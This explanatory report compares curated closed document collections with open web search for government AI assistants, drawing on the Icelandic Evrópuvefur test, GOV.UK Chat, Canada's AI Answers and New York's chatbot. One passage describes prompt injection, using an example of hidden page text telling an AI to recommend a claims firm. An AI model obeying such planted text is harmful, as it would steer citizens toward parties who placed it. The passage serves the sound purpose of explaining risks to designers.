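# Curated Closed Knowledge Bases or Open Web Access for High-Stakes Government AI

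## What is the choice, and how do the two designs work?

Government bodies use large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text, to answer questions from the public and from their own staff. A model working alone answers from what it absorbed in training, which may be old or wrong, so an agency will often have the system look up documents first and write from those. Someone has to decide which documents the system may use. In a closed collection, it may retrieve only documents that an institution chooses and maintains. In open web search, the model sends queries to a search engine and reads pages that anyone may have written. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two routes for public bodies that want answers to rest on real material and not on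 the model's "parametric memory", meaning what training has left in the model's internal numbers. Many working systems mix the two.

A person in England who looks after a disabled parent for 40 hours a week and earns £200 a week after deductions might ask in December 2026 whether they can get Carer's Allowance, a weekly state payment for unpaid carers. According to Citizens Advice's *Carer's Allowance*, a claimant must usually be 16 or over, be out of full-time education, spend at least 35 hours a week caring and earn no more than £204 a week after tax and some other deductions. This person's earnings are within the limit. But according to Which?'s *Carer's Allowance explained*, the limit was £151 in 2024-25 and £196 in 2025-26 before rising to £204 in 2026-27, so a system that uses either older figure will wrongly tell them they earn too much.

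A wrong answer here does more harm than a wrong answer about a film. The carer cannot take the claim to a rival department, and as Einarsson and colleagues note, citizens often have little choice but to turn to a public service. Errors are also hard to reverse. *Government to accept key recommendations of Sayce review on Carer's Allowance* describes how unclear official guidance, in place from 2015 to summer 2025, left carers with unexpected debts, which the Department for Work and Pensions now has to reassess case by case. That case did not involve a chatbot. The answer also carries official authority, so a carer who hears "no" from a government assistant may never apply. These features make a government use high-stakes. Legal research for a court and intelligence for a military commander largely share them, since the people affected by the result have no say in which tool produced it.

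### The closed collection, step by step

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. Web search also fits that definition, though people often use the term only for closed collections. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, is a well-documented case. Most of what follows comes from *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the Government Digital Service's public record of how the tool works.

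Before anyone asks a question, a filter goes through more than 700,000 GOV.UK pages and removes the types of document likely to contain personal data, which leaves about 100,000. Software then splits each page at its headings into passages, roughly 700,000 in total. Where the cuts fall affects what a search can find. Mușetoiu (2026), in *RAGAL*, reports on an assistant for technical support staff at Romania's rural investment agency, which cut its documents into blocks of 1,024 characters. In 73% of the 1,362 past support tickets that contained a repair script, the script ended up in a different block from the description of the problem, so a search that found the description would miss the script. In the carer's case, a bad cut could separate the earnings limit from the list of deductions that a claimant may subtract first.

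Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers (1,024 of them in the Romanian system), so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the carer's question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector as well, and the software looks for the passages whose vectors lie nearest. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

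cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the question and p is a passage. The value is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a simplified example with two numbers instead of a thousand, the question is (0.8, 0.6), a passage on carers' earnings is (0.6, 0.8) and a passage on fishing licences is (0.8, −0.6). The earnings passage scores 0.96 and the fishing passage 0.28, so the system selects the earnings passage. This is how it can match "can I claim for looking after my mum if I work part-time?" to a passage that shares almost no words with the question.

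However, a passage can be close in meaning to the question and still be wrong. A passage that sets the limit at £151 and one that sets it at £204 are about the same thing, so their vectors will be almost identical, and the system needs other information to tell them apart. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a second ranking step that uses information about each page, such as its document type, to rank more current and relevant material higher. The publishing system also sends each new or updated page to the index, so the new figure should replace the old one automatically.

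Finally, the software adds the best passages to the model's input, along with the question and an instruction to answer only from those passages. The model writes a reply, which the user sees with links to the source pages. In GOV.UK Chat, another model call checks the reply for tone, quality and unwanted advice before the user sees it.

### Web search, step by step

In web search, nobody prepares the documents. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes a loop that begins when the model decides whether to search. It tends to search for things that change, such as current prices and rates, and to answer directly when it treats something as settled knowledge. If it searches, it writes its own query, which usually differs from the user's sentence. In an example from Google, whose Gemini models work in much the same way, the question "Who won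 the euro 2024?" becomes the query "UEFA Euro 2024 winner".

For the carer, the query might be "Carer's Allowance earnings limit 2026-27". The search engine returns a list of results with titles, addresses, text and some indication of age. The model reads the results, sets some aside, may open a page in full, and writes another query if the results contain too little information or contradict each other. Anthropic says the model usually runs one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for comparative research. In newer versions, the model can also write code to filter the results before it reads them. Finally, it writes an answer with citations.

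The search for this question returns both correct and outdated figures. Citizens Advice and Which? give the correct limit, but Money Guide's *Carer's Allowance earnings limit rises to £196 a week* presents last year's limit as the one for 2026/27, and Pocketwise lists £151, which is two years out of date, under a 2026/27 label. A capable model will often notice the conflict and look for the official page, but nothing in the loop requires it to. In the closed design, officials chose which pages could be used before the question arrived. In the open design, that choice is made in a few seconds by a search company's ranking and the model's own judgment, and it may be different next week.

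### Two meanings of "closed"

The word "closed" can mean two things. It can mean that the system restricts who can add text to what it reads, or that questions and anything the system derives from them stay within the institution's network. A system can have either property without the other.

GOV.UK Chat is largely closed in both its text and its network. According to its privacy notice, from the Government Digital Service, it does not search external sites and processes questions within infrastructure that the service controls, although that infrastructure is a private account on Amazon's cloud running a model from Anthropic. The Icelandic service that Einarsson and colleagues studied has a closed mode that restricts the text but not the network. In that mode, it uses only articles that experts wrote and editors approved, but it sends the question and the retrieved articles to Google's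 Gemini models to get an answer.

The Romanian assistant is the reverse. Mușetoiu built it so that no text leaves the premises, and even training and testing ran on the agency's own machines. But most of the text it draws on comes from 15,073 resolved support tickets, some of which contain complaints that applicants filed. People outside the agency can therefore get text to the model even though they can't log in to its network. A security certificate also doesn't establish who wrote the text a model receives. For example, the US Department of War certifies its GenAI.mil platform for controlled information and also connects it to Google Search.

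Web access also sends information out of an agency, which is easy to overlook because a search query looks harmless. Microsoft's documentation for its office assistant Copilot gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of an internal strategy document on clean energy and wants to know whether Fabrikam, a made-up company, has announced anything similar. Copilot sends the search engine the words "Fabrikam clean energy policy announcements". The document itself isn't sent, but the query reveals its theme and the company's name. That hardly matters for a benefits question, but a fraud investigator's or intelligence analyst's query may itself be secret. The Queensland Government's *Controlling the exposure of data with M365 copilot and Microsoft copilot* (2024), a guideline in force until February 2026, warned agencies that users cannot anticipate what such queries will contain, and recommended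 that they consider switching the feature off where the risk of exposure was unacceptable.

### The model is never closed

A closed collection limits what the system retrieves, but it does not remove what the model learned in training, mostly from the web. According to the Government Digital Service's public record, GOV.UK Chat instructs the model to ignore its training data, but this does not erase what the model learned. Some of that material probably came from the government's own site, since *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) points to experimental evidence that GOV.UK pages are an important part of what models learn from. A model trained on the 2024 versions of those pages may well have retained the £151 figure. If retrieval then fails to find the passage on earnings, the model can use that figure instead, and the answer will read as if the figure had been retrieved.

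Instructions help, but how much depends on the model. While choosing a model for the Romanian assistant, Mușetoiu rejected one that invented a legal ceiling of €1 million despite being explicitly told not to guess. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) makes two compatible statements to users: the tool answers only from GOV.UK guidance, and AI tools can confidently provide false information.

### Five ways to go wrong

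*Staleness* means that a record was once true but no longer is. The official page *Carer's Allowance* gave the limit as £151 in May 2024. A collection not updated since then would still give that figure, with an official link to support it.

A *coverage gap* is a question whose answer exists but is missing from the collection searched. Suppose the carer moves to Glasgow. Scotland has its own Carer Support Payment, and Carers UK's *You may be entitled to a benefit called Carer's Allowance* sends people who move there to mygov.scot, a separate site. A system that searches only GOV.UK pages may be able to do little more than refer the carer to that site.

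*Curator bias* is a tilt in answers caused by what curators include, leave out, rank or rewrite. It can occur even when they act in good faith. For example, if a benefits collection held the department's rules on recovering overpayments but no advice on how to challenge an overpayment, answers drawn from it would be accurate but favour the department.

*Contamination* is false, planted or low-quality material that retrieval brings into an answer. Here it would come from the Money Guide and Pocketwise pages, very likely without anyone intending harm. This case overlaps a little with staleness, since both pages give figures that were once correct.

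*Prompt injection* is text inside retrieved material that the model treats as an instruction rather than information. A page about Carer's Allowance might include a line, invisible to human readers, that tells any AI system to recommend a particular claims-handling firm. The attack is possible because the model receives the agency's instructions and the retrieved page as one continuous text.

The first three problems are generally worst in closed collections and the other two on the web, but the division isn't strict. Web pages also go stale, search engines also rank and omit material, and the Romanian tickets show that outsiders can write into a closed store. The list also leaves out official guidance that is faulty from the start, such as the guidance that put carers into debt. A closed collection would have passed that guidance on unchanged.

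### Terms for judging an answer

*Misgrounding* means citing a real source that does not support the claim. For example, the assistant might tell a carer who studies 25 hours a week that they qualify, and link to the official page, even though the rules on that page exclude anyone studying 21 hours or more. Readers who take a working link as proof will not catch this error.

*Abstention* is when the system tells the user that it cannot answer from its sources. That may be the best reply available for the carer in Glasgow, but an assistant that abstains too readily is useless. GOV.UK Chat also has an option between answering and abstaining, which the Government Digital Service calls a "partial" answer. It directs the user to the most relevant guidance available.

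*Precision* and *recall* measure the retrieval step. Precision is the share of retrieved items that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant items that the system retrieved. Suppose the collection holds eight passages relevant to the carer's question, and the system fetches ten passages, six of which are relevant. Precision is 6/10, or 60%, and recall is 6/8, or 75%. Fetching 40 passages might catch all eight and raise recall to 100%, but precision would drop to 20% and the model would have 32 irrelevant passages to read. In benefits work, low recall is the more harmful fault and the harder one to notice, because one of the two missing passages may be the rule that half of a person's pension contributions come off their earnings, which decides the case for a carer just above the limit.

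These numbers can change considerably even when the model that writes the answers stays the same. Mușetoiu tested the Romanian system with 300 real support requests, each with one past ticket that counted as the right match. The standard embedding model put that ticket among the first ten results 66% of the time, and a version trained further on the agency's own tickets did so 85% of the time. Both figures count only tickets that were already in the pool. A benefits assistant could likewise reach 100% recall on its own collection even if that collection contained nothing to help the carer in Glasgow.

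## What happened when one public service tested both designs on the same questions?

In the spring of 2026, Iceland was preparing to vote on whether to reopen talks about joining the European Union, and the University of Iceland was reviving Evrópuvefur, a website that answers the public's questions about the EU. The site opened in 2011, during an earlier membership bid, and was largely inactive after the government suspended that bid in 2013. The state funds the site but has no say over what it publishes. The government provided 5 million krónur (about €34,900) in December 2025 to update it, according to ODIHR (2026), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The revived site's planned AI assistant could draw on either the site's old articles or the web. Before the launch, Einarsson and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the university unit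 that runs the site, put the same questions to both designs. They released the results as a preprint in July.

### The set-up

The closed collection was the site's archive of 742 answers, which 87 contributors wrote between 2011 and 2013. Editors approved every answer, and about 670 concern the EU. Nobody had updated the answers since. The Gemini model that wrote the replies was instructed to indicate when the retrieved articles didn't contain enough information.

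In the web mode, the model's instructions listed domains to prefer and told it to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites, but nothing enforced these instructions. The team left Evrópuvefur off the list to measure the quality of everything else the model found.

The team had no real users yet, so it had to generate the questions. It took material from ESB Vaktin, a fact-checking site that a doctoral student in statistics had built to follow the referendum debate. Software grouped the material by theme, and a Gemini model wrote 287 questions from passages that covered each theme broadly. Of these, 83 were about the positions people took in the debate, and 67 asked for reasoning about policy. The rest covered history (49), common misconceptions (45), comparisons with countries such as Norway (31) and the referendum itself (12).

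The reviewers were five social science students with a background in European affairs: three master's students, a doctoral student and an undergraduate. They earned about €10 per answer. They reviewed 449 of the 574 answers (262 closed and 187 web), some more than once, for a total of 551 evaluations. Each evaluation asked seven yes-or-no questions: whether the answer addressed the question, got its facts right, used relevant sources, avoided inventing things, kept to a sensible scope, read well in Icelandic, and was good enough for an editor to publish with only minor changes. Reviewers could also flag any cited source as unfit and explain why.

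### Coverage

Reviewers found that the answer addressed the question in 91.5% of web evaluations and 48.5% of closed ones. Easier questions can't explain the gap, because it also appeared in the 179 questions for which they reviewed both versions. In 82 of these, only the web answer addressed the question, and in 8, only the closed answer did.

The closed mode usually failed by abstaining. Of its replies that missed the question, 87% contained a stock sentence saying that Evrópuvefur's material was insufficient. Einarsson and colleagues consider this close to what a public service should do, and it is better than a confident guess. But it doesn't help voters much, and they may well ask a general chatbot instead. The same sentence appeared in 70% of all closed answers, well above the share that failed, so many replies must have contained something useful as well as the stock sentence.

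The web mode failed in only nineteen evaluations, and for different reasons. In one case the model returned notes on what it was searching for instead of an answer. Several replies addressed a slightly different question, often because the original rested on a false premise, such as that Iceland had adopted its 2011 draft constitution.

Abstaining can also lower a system's other scores, because a reviewer may not count a reply without an answer as accurate or publishable. The table shows the scores when only evaluations that passed "answers the question" are counted (159 closed and 204 web).

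| Share of evaluations that passed | Closed, all | Web, all | Closed, answered | Web, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factually accurate | 71.0% | 80.7% | 89% | 85% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 85.4% | 78.9% | 92% | 81% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52.4% | 67.3% | 87% | 72% |

The web mode no longer has its ten-point lead in accuracy, and the remaining four-point difference could be due to chance. The closed mode moves well ahead on answers an editor could publish, and it leads on relevant sources by 78% to 65%.

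The last two columns cover different sets of questions, because removing the unanswered ones takes out half of the closed evaluations and hardly any of the web ones. They therefore don't show that the closed design gives better answers to the same questions. The closed mode had expert articles to work from on the questions it answered, and those questions may have been easier for any system. A fairer test would use only the questions that both modes answered. On the 179 matched questions, with abstentions included, the web mode passed an average of 4.75 of the six remaining criteria and the closed mode passed 4.19.

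Einarsson and colleagues attribute the abstentions to coverage, because the archive stops in 2013 and the debate continued. Coverage very likely explains most of them, but the results by question type don't fit that explanation perfectly. The closed mode failed in 59% of evaluations on positions in the debate, as one would expect. But it also failed in 55% of those on history, where old articles should be most useful, and in only 31% of those on the referendum itself, although that group is small. An abstention looks the same to a reviewer whether the archive has no relevant article (a coverage gap) or the search missed one that exists (low recall). The study doesn't separate the two, and an agency would need to, because adding articles fixes only coverage gaps.

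### Why the flag rates are not like for like

Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers (35%) and in 16 of the 262 closed answers (6%). The review form listed different reasons for flagging each type of source, so these rates don't show that web sources are about six times as likely to be bad. Reviewers could flag an archive article only as "outdated", because editors had already approved the articles. They could flag a web page only as "not trustworthy" or "irrelevant". The form had no option for a one-sided archive article or an outdated web page, although a few reviewers mentioned outdated web pages in their comments.

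The number of sources also matters, because each one was another chance for a flag. The web answers cited 5.8 sources on average, and reviewers flagged about 10% of the 1,088 web citations.

The yes-or-no question about relevance applied to both modes in the same terms, so it is the closest thing here to a fair comparison of sources. The two modes did not differ on it across all evaluations, but the closed mode led by 13 points among answered questions. This is a much smaller gap than 35% against 6%.

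The web flags are more informative when considered alone. Of the 110 flags, 87 were for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance. In the 77 written comments on web sources, the most common complaints were that the outlet was partisan (17), that the page was an opinion piece (16) and that the answer cited a secondary report when the primary source was available (15). Útvarp Saga, a broadcaster that openly opposes EU membership, drew 12 flags, more than any other outlet. A reviewer also objected to a page from the European Movement, which is pro-EU.

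An answer could be correct even if a reviewer flagged its source. One reviewer flagged an unfamiliar news site while noting that all its information seemed correct. Another objected to a source when an answer used it for facts, but called it "very appropriate" for a question about public debate. This difference matters because 83 of the 287 questions concern positions in a debate, for which an opinion piece may be the natural evidence. Some reviewers asked for peer-reviewed work, an academic standard stricter than most public information services would apply.

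### Good answers on weak sources

Einarsson and colleagues tested whether badly sourced answers were also worse in other ways, which would let an ordinary quality check catch them. They compared web answers that had at least one flagged source with web answers that had none. The flagged answers were almost as likely to address the question (90% against 93%) and keep to a sensible scope (90% against 95%). Somewhat fewer read well (73% against 83%) or avoided invented content (84% against 92%). None of these differences was statistically significant.

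They conclude that an answer's fluency and fit to the topic give no information about its sources. That is a little too strong, because all four differences are in the same direction and a study with 65 flagged answers could easily miss a modest effect. But even if the differences are real, they are too small to help a reader judge the sources of a single answer.

The flagged group did much worse on whether an editor could publish the answer, at 47% against 81%. The study takes this as a sign that a reviewer's overall judgment reflects something the narrower criteria miss. A simpler explanation is that the same reviewer flagged the source and scored the answer in one sitting, and replacing a bad source counts as an edit.

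Using a weak source is a different fault from misgrounding, because the answer may report the source faithfully. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in AI search, argues that an answer faithful to an unsuitable source looks just like a trustworthy one. A check that compares each sentence with its citation would not catch the problem.

### What a list of trusted domains did

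The web mode had produced these flags even though its prompt specified which sites to prefer. To measure the effect of that instruction, the team ran all 287 questions through the web mode twice more, once with the full prompt and once without the section on choosing sources, keeping everything else identical. Of the 574 requests, 549 returned an answer.

The instruction raised the share of citations that went to domains on the list from 12% (of 1,330) without the section to 21% (of 1,183) with it. Even with the section, about four in five citations went to other domains.

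The experiment measured compliance with the list, not the quality of sources. Much of what lay off the list was ordinary Icelandic journalism, and nobody reviewed these citations. The section that the team removed also contained the warning against blogs and opinion columns, so the test covers the whole instruction. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that a web-searching system will stay on reputable sites if told to. Experiments on other models suggest something similar. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested how models choose between conflicting sources. Instructions to consider credibility made the OLMo family of models less likely to side with whatever was repeated most, but did not make their choices consistent with their own ranking of sources.

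### The missing broadcaster

RÚV is Iceland's public broadcaster and its most widely used news source. In a 2024 survey by the country's Media Commission, 62% of respondents with an opinion considered it independent of political interests, the highest figure for any outlet. The system never cited RÚV in the 287 web answers generated for the review, but it cited Útvarp Saga, which 15% considered independent, in 30 of them.

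In the prompt experiment, RÚV received 50 citations both with and without the list, and Útvarp Saga received 10 both times. Einarsson and colleagues also scored each outlet by the share of its audience on the right minus the share on the left, and averaged the scores over all citations. This average also shifted, from +0.17 in the original answers to −0.01 in both versions of the experiment, compared with zero for the population.

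The experiment used the same model, questions and search tool as the original. It ran a few days apart from the original and required the model to return its citations as a structured list, whereas the original system let it write references at the end of ordinary text. The team also followed the search tool's redirect links to their final pages before counting, so the counting method could explain part of the difference. The study does not establish which of these mattered. The team concluded that the sources an assistant cites depend on the whole configuration, and that a measurement of one set-up does not automatically apply to another, even one that looks the same on paper.

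This is probably the most useful finding for an agency, because suppliers change such details all the time. It is also a reason to be wary of general claims about which sites AI search favors. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) put almost 56,000 questions to six AI search engines and two ordinary ones, and found that the AI engines returned less popular sites on average than the ordinary ones. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that chatbots cite more prominent sites than those in their search results as a whole. These findings can both be true because only the first compares AI engines with ordinary ones. In *Verified Misguidance*, 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality was between providers, which suggests that the choice of search service matters more than which model writes the answer.

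### How far the results carry

The main result, 91.5% against 48.5%, depends heavily on the questions and the archive. The questions came from the debate of 2026 and the archive from 2011 to 2013, so the closed mode was bound to do poorly. The web mode could also often look up the source of the questions, an advantage that gets little attention in the study. The questions came from material on ESB Vaktin, which is open to any search engine and was the site the web mode cited most, 84 times. ESB Vaktin isn't a neutral standard either. It supplied both the questions and the trusted-domain list, and according to ODIHR its content is written with the help of Anthropic's Claude and checked by a statistician before publication.

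In a US study, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested a curated collection that did cover the questions. They asked 15 models to predict the verdicts that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had given on more than 6,000 political claims. They scored the models with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each possible verdict and averages the results. A perfect score is 1. Models working from memory scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles are on the web. When the models received summaries from a curated collection of those articles, their scores rose by 233% on average, and the best reached 0.90.

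That test favours the closed design as strongly as the Icelandic test disadvantages it, because every claim had a matching article in the collection and every summary stated the verdict that the model had to predict. The models tested are also old by now. The two studies suggest that a closed collection does very well on questions it covers and badly on those it doesn't. Neither study measures how well the design would work for an agency whose collection has coverage between these two extremes.

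The reviewing had weaknesses too. Reviewers always knew which mode they were judging because they could see whether a citation led to the archive or to an outside site. Only 82 of the 449 answers had more than one reviewer. On those, reviewers agreed 66% of the time on whether the answer addressed the question and 63% of the time on whether an editor could publish it. Correcting for chance agreement gives scores of 0.39 and 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The coverage gap is wide enough to hold despite these weaknesses. The closed mode's lead on publishability is less certain because reviewers disagreed most about that criterion.

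There is even less support for the source flags. Two reviewers independently flagged a source on only six answers, so the 35% mostly reflects objections from a single student. Students of European affairs may also lean towards the EU, and the study acknowledges that this could have affected which outlets they distrusted.

Finally, the study covered only one service, on one topic, in Icelandic, which has about 370,000 speakers. Good Icelandic pages on many of these questions are scarce, so weak pages are more likely to surface in a search, and it is easier to get planted material in front of a model. An English-language service would probably have a smaller problem with web sources, but the study did not measure how much smaller.

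### The case against an approved list

Asking the model to prefer good sites achieves little. Einarsson and colleagues accept that blocking all other sites would improve reliability, but they advise against treating this as the simple answer, mainly because it concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains the list. That power is uncomfortable for a public body to hold, especially before a vote, and is hard to reconcile with open access to information. They add that people disagree about what makes a source trustworthy, and that it isn't obvious an AI provider should decide.

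Their own list shows the danger more clearly than their argument does. It contains dozens of official and academic sites, but not RÚV, the news source that Icelanders use most and consider most independent. If the list had been binding, the assistant could never have cited RÚV. The list also places European Movement Ireland, an organisation that promotes Ireland's ties with the EU, under "reputable news outlets". Nobody seems to have intended either result. The list came from another project, which had classified sites for its own purposes.

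On the other hand, an agency that declines to choose sources leaves the choice to a search company's ranking, which favoured Útvarp Saga over RÚV in the original run of this system. People can at least read and challenge a public list. The objection therefore seems stronger against a list that nobody reviews than against lists in general.

The study suggests three lighter measures, none of which it tested: showing readers where the material comes from, having independent experts label sources, and letting users restrict the domains for their own question. Its most practical suggestion is to let the web mode also search Evrópuvefur's own archive, because reviewers noticed several times that the site had a better article than the page the model cited.

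By mid-July the revived site had an AI-assisted search function. According to the service's description, reported by ODIHR, it draws on publicly available, editorially fact-checked academic publications by Icelandic scholars. That sounds much closer to the closed design than to open web search, though it's unclear from the description whether the collection had grown since the test. On 29 August voters rejected new talks, with 52.8% against (Michigan Public, *Icelanders vote 'no' to talks aimed at joining the EU*, 2026). No later version of the study or results from the live service appear to have been published by early December, so it isn't publicly known how often the assistant told voters that it could not answer.

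## How well do government assistants limited to official pages perform?

The Icelandic archive was small and thirteen years out of date, so it couldn't show how a closed collection performs when it holds most of the answers. GOV.UK Chat is a better test because, by its launch in 2026, it drew on about 80,000 pages of guidance, which British government departments keep revising.

### From prototype to launch

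The Government Digital Service (GDS) built its first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023. Nearly 70% of early users found it useful, but the tests also showed that it needed to be safer and more accurate. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) describes the two public pilots that followed. In one, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the other, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks, using a version in the GOV.UK phone app. GDS opened the tool to all app users on 26 March 2026 without publicity, and more than 7,800 people had used it by the official launch on 14 May, according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (GDS, 2026). In August, GDS still described it as experimental in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026).

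The finished tool retrieves passages and writes replies, but a language model first sorts each message by what the user wants, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK guidance can answer, and picks a way to respond. The tool doesn't give advice, so it points people who ask for it to relevant guidance. It can also ask users to clarify ambiguous questions. One set of safety checks blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes a reply, and another examines the reply.

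The team judged each change to the system against six criteria:

- *Groundedness*: the reply strictly follows the GOV.UK content that the system retrieved.
- *Relevance and answer rate*: the reply addresses the question, and the system deals properly with questions outside its scope.
- *Factual accuracy*: every fact in the reply matches a GOV.UK source.
- *Factual completeness*: the reply includes all the necessary details.
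- *Reliability*: performance and answers stay consistent.
- *Reputational safety*: the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content stays low.

Each change aimed to improve at least one of these without making the others worse.

### What the 90% figure means

Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest, which the Government Digital Service credits to its own data scientists and better underlying models. Subject experts and automated tools score the answers strictly, counting an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many failed answers address only part of the question, so the remaining 10% isn't all false information. However, the service's account doesn't separate the experts' scores from the software's or give scores by topic.

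The tool answers 88% of in-scope questions. The service doesn't specify whether the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions the tool answered. If it does, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90), 9% get a flawed one and 12% get none.

An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average, partly because the newest models are more capable but slower. Satisfaction rose in tests when the team simulated faster replies. The service is considering showing the first part of an answer while the model writes the rest, but it would have to redesign some of its safety checks, presumably because those checks run on the whole reply.

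In a survey of app users, 73% found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied. These figures appear to come from just 45 responses, and they don't measure accuracy, since a person may well find a clear but wrong answer useful. The service also reports that its tool scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but it gives no figures for those assistants.

### An outside test on tax questions

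In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guides for the public, asked the app a series of common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers in detail.

The chatbot answered one question well, about whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to file a tax return. It correctly said that this was below the £10,000 of savings income at which people must register. It added that other factors might still require a return, and explained how the tax authority collects tax from people who don't file one.

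In another answer, the chatbot wrongly said that no capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister. It left out the rule that the tax system generally treats a gift as a sale at market value. If the giver bought the house for £150,000 and it is now worth £250,000, they have made a taxable gain of £100,000, before any reliefs, even though they received no money.

The third answer was partly right. A user with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they had to repay their winter fuel payment, which helps older people with heating costs. The chatbot began with a confident "No". But anyone whose total taxable income is over £35,000 may have to repay it, and a person with this pension and £3,000 of rental income would be over that limit. The answer later suggested checking total income against the threshold, but someone who read only the first line would miss this.

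LITRG concluded that accuracy on tax was below the official 90%. It published no percentage and acknowledged that its sample was much smaller, so the test doesn't refute the official figure, an average across all topics. Accuracy on tax still matters because tax was among the subjects people asked about most after the March release. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that the collection excludes the tax authority's manuals, which explain the rules in more depth. That may account for some missing exceptions, but probably not for the rule on gifts, which is basic enough for ordinary guidance to cover.

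### Why answers leave things out

Official guidance has to serve everyone. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* points out that a single GOV.UK page can contain several conditional rules, such as one for people under 18 and another for people who aren't British citizens. A chatbot writes a much shorter text for one person, so it has to choose which conditions to keep. If it drops one that matters, the answer can mislead even if every sentence in it is true.

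Often the model can't tell which conditions matter because the user hasn't mentioned the deciding fact. The pensioner mentioned a pension but no other income. A good reply would have asked about other income or stated the condition in its first sentence. Retrieval can also cause omissions if an exception is in a different passage from the main rule and the search misses it.

Automated checks are also better at catching unsupported claims than omissions. Suppose a full answer needs five facts and the reply gives only two of them, both supported by the source. Its precision is 100%, but its recall is 40%. A groundedness check works like precision, because it looks for support for each claim in the reply. To detect the three missing facts, it would need a full answer for comparison, which an expert usually has to write in advance.

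Human agents also leave things out. In early 2025, auditors phoned the Canada Revenue Agency with general questions. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) found that 56% of answers on benefits were accurate but only 33% were complete. For business taxes the figures were 54% and 31%, and for individual taxes both were 17%. In *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025), the agency objects that the 17% comes from 50 calls and that general enquiries make up only about a fifth of all calls. Even so, a chatbot that sometimes omits an exception isn't necessarily worse than the helpline.

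### Accuracy figures from Canada and New York

Canada has also tested a general assistant, AI Answers, which uses only federal government websites. It searches them when a question arrives and downloads the pages it needs, instead of keeping an index. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) reports accuracy of 94%, 95% and 96.7% in three trials that ended in January 2026, with 7,851 questions in total. Staff with subject expertise scored the answers to about 30% of the questions, with some help from software in the last trial.

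These figures are higher than GOV.UK Chat's 90%, but the scoring rules differ. The Canadian team also counted "golden" answers, meaning answers that were both fully correct and useful. In the second trial, 95% of answers contained no error, but only 80.5% were golden. GOV.UK Chat's rule, which requires an answer to meet every standard, may be closer to the golden measure. The most common complaint in the third trial was that a citation led to a general topic page instead of the page the user needed. The departments that scored answers also found outdated instructions and gaps on their own websites, which the assistant could only pass on or work around.

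New York City's chatbot for business owners shows that an official accuracy figure can be a poor guide to reliability. The city launched the chatbot in September 2023 as part of MyCity, a project to bring city services onto one website. In 2024, reporters found that some of its answers contradicted the rules outright and would have led firms to break the law. As The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts, it told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips and suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers. It also said shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage.

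*New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that the city kept the chatbot online despite the criticism. The city added disclaimers, improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the tool would take. Almost two years later, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot still gave different answers to identical questions. It turned down a question about business waste as outside its knowledge, then answered in detail when the auditors asked again. Even typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result. In the city's own review, the chatbot left unanswered 23 of the 48 questions it should have answered.

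The city nevertheless claimed accuracy of more than 95%. The auditors found that it had based this figure on the number of prompts recorded instead of the number of questions asked. When calculated using questions, the rates for August 2025 fell to between 84.8% and 92.7%, and even these didn't count answers that the city had labelled "Room for Improvement". Of the 70 people who left feedback that summer, 50 were negative, but the 70 were a small, self-selected group among users who asked more than 2,200 questions.

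The corrected range is close to GOV.UK Chat's 90%, but the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the New York tool "functionally unusable" and listed it among his budget savings. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026. Neither the reporters nor the auditors identified the cause of the illegal advice, so it isn't clear whether retrieval missed the right pages or the model failed to use them.

### What the official collection adds

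*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* shows how models do on the same kind of question without a collection to search. Its team, led by the Open Data Institute in London, had a model write 22,066 questions and expected answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages, imitating the way people ask for help on forums such as Reddit. Eleven other models, all from 2025 or earlier, then answered a sample of the questions from memory. Software split each answer into single claims and checked them against the expected answer. The score combines precision and recall:

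P = S / M, R = min(S / K, 1), F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here S is the number of supported claims, M is the number of claims in the model's answer and K is the number of facts in the expected answer. If a model makes 12 claims, 9 of them supported, and the expected answer has 8 facts, then P is 0.75, R is 1 and the score is 0.86.

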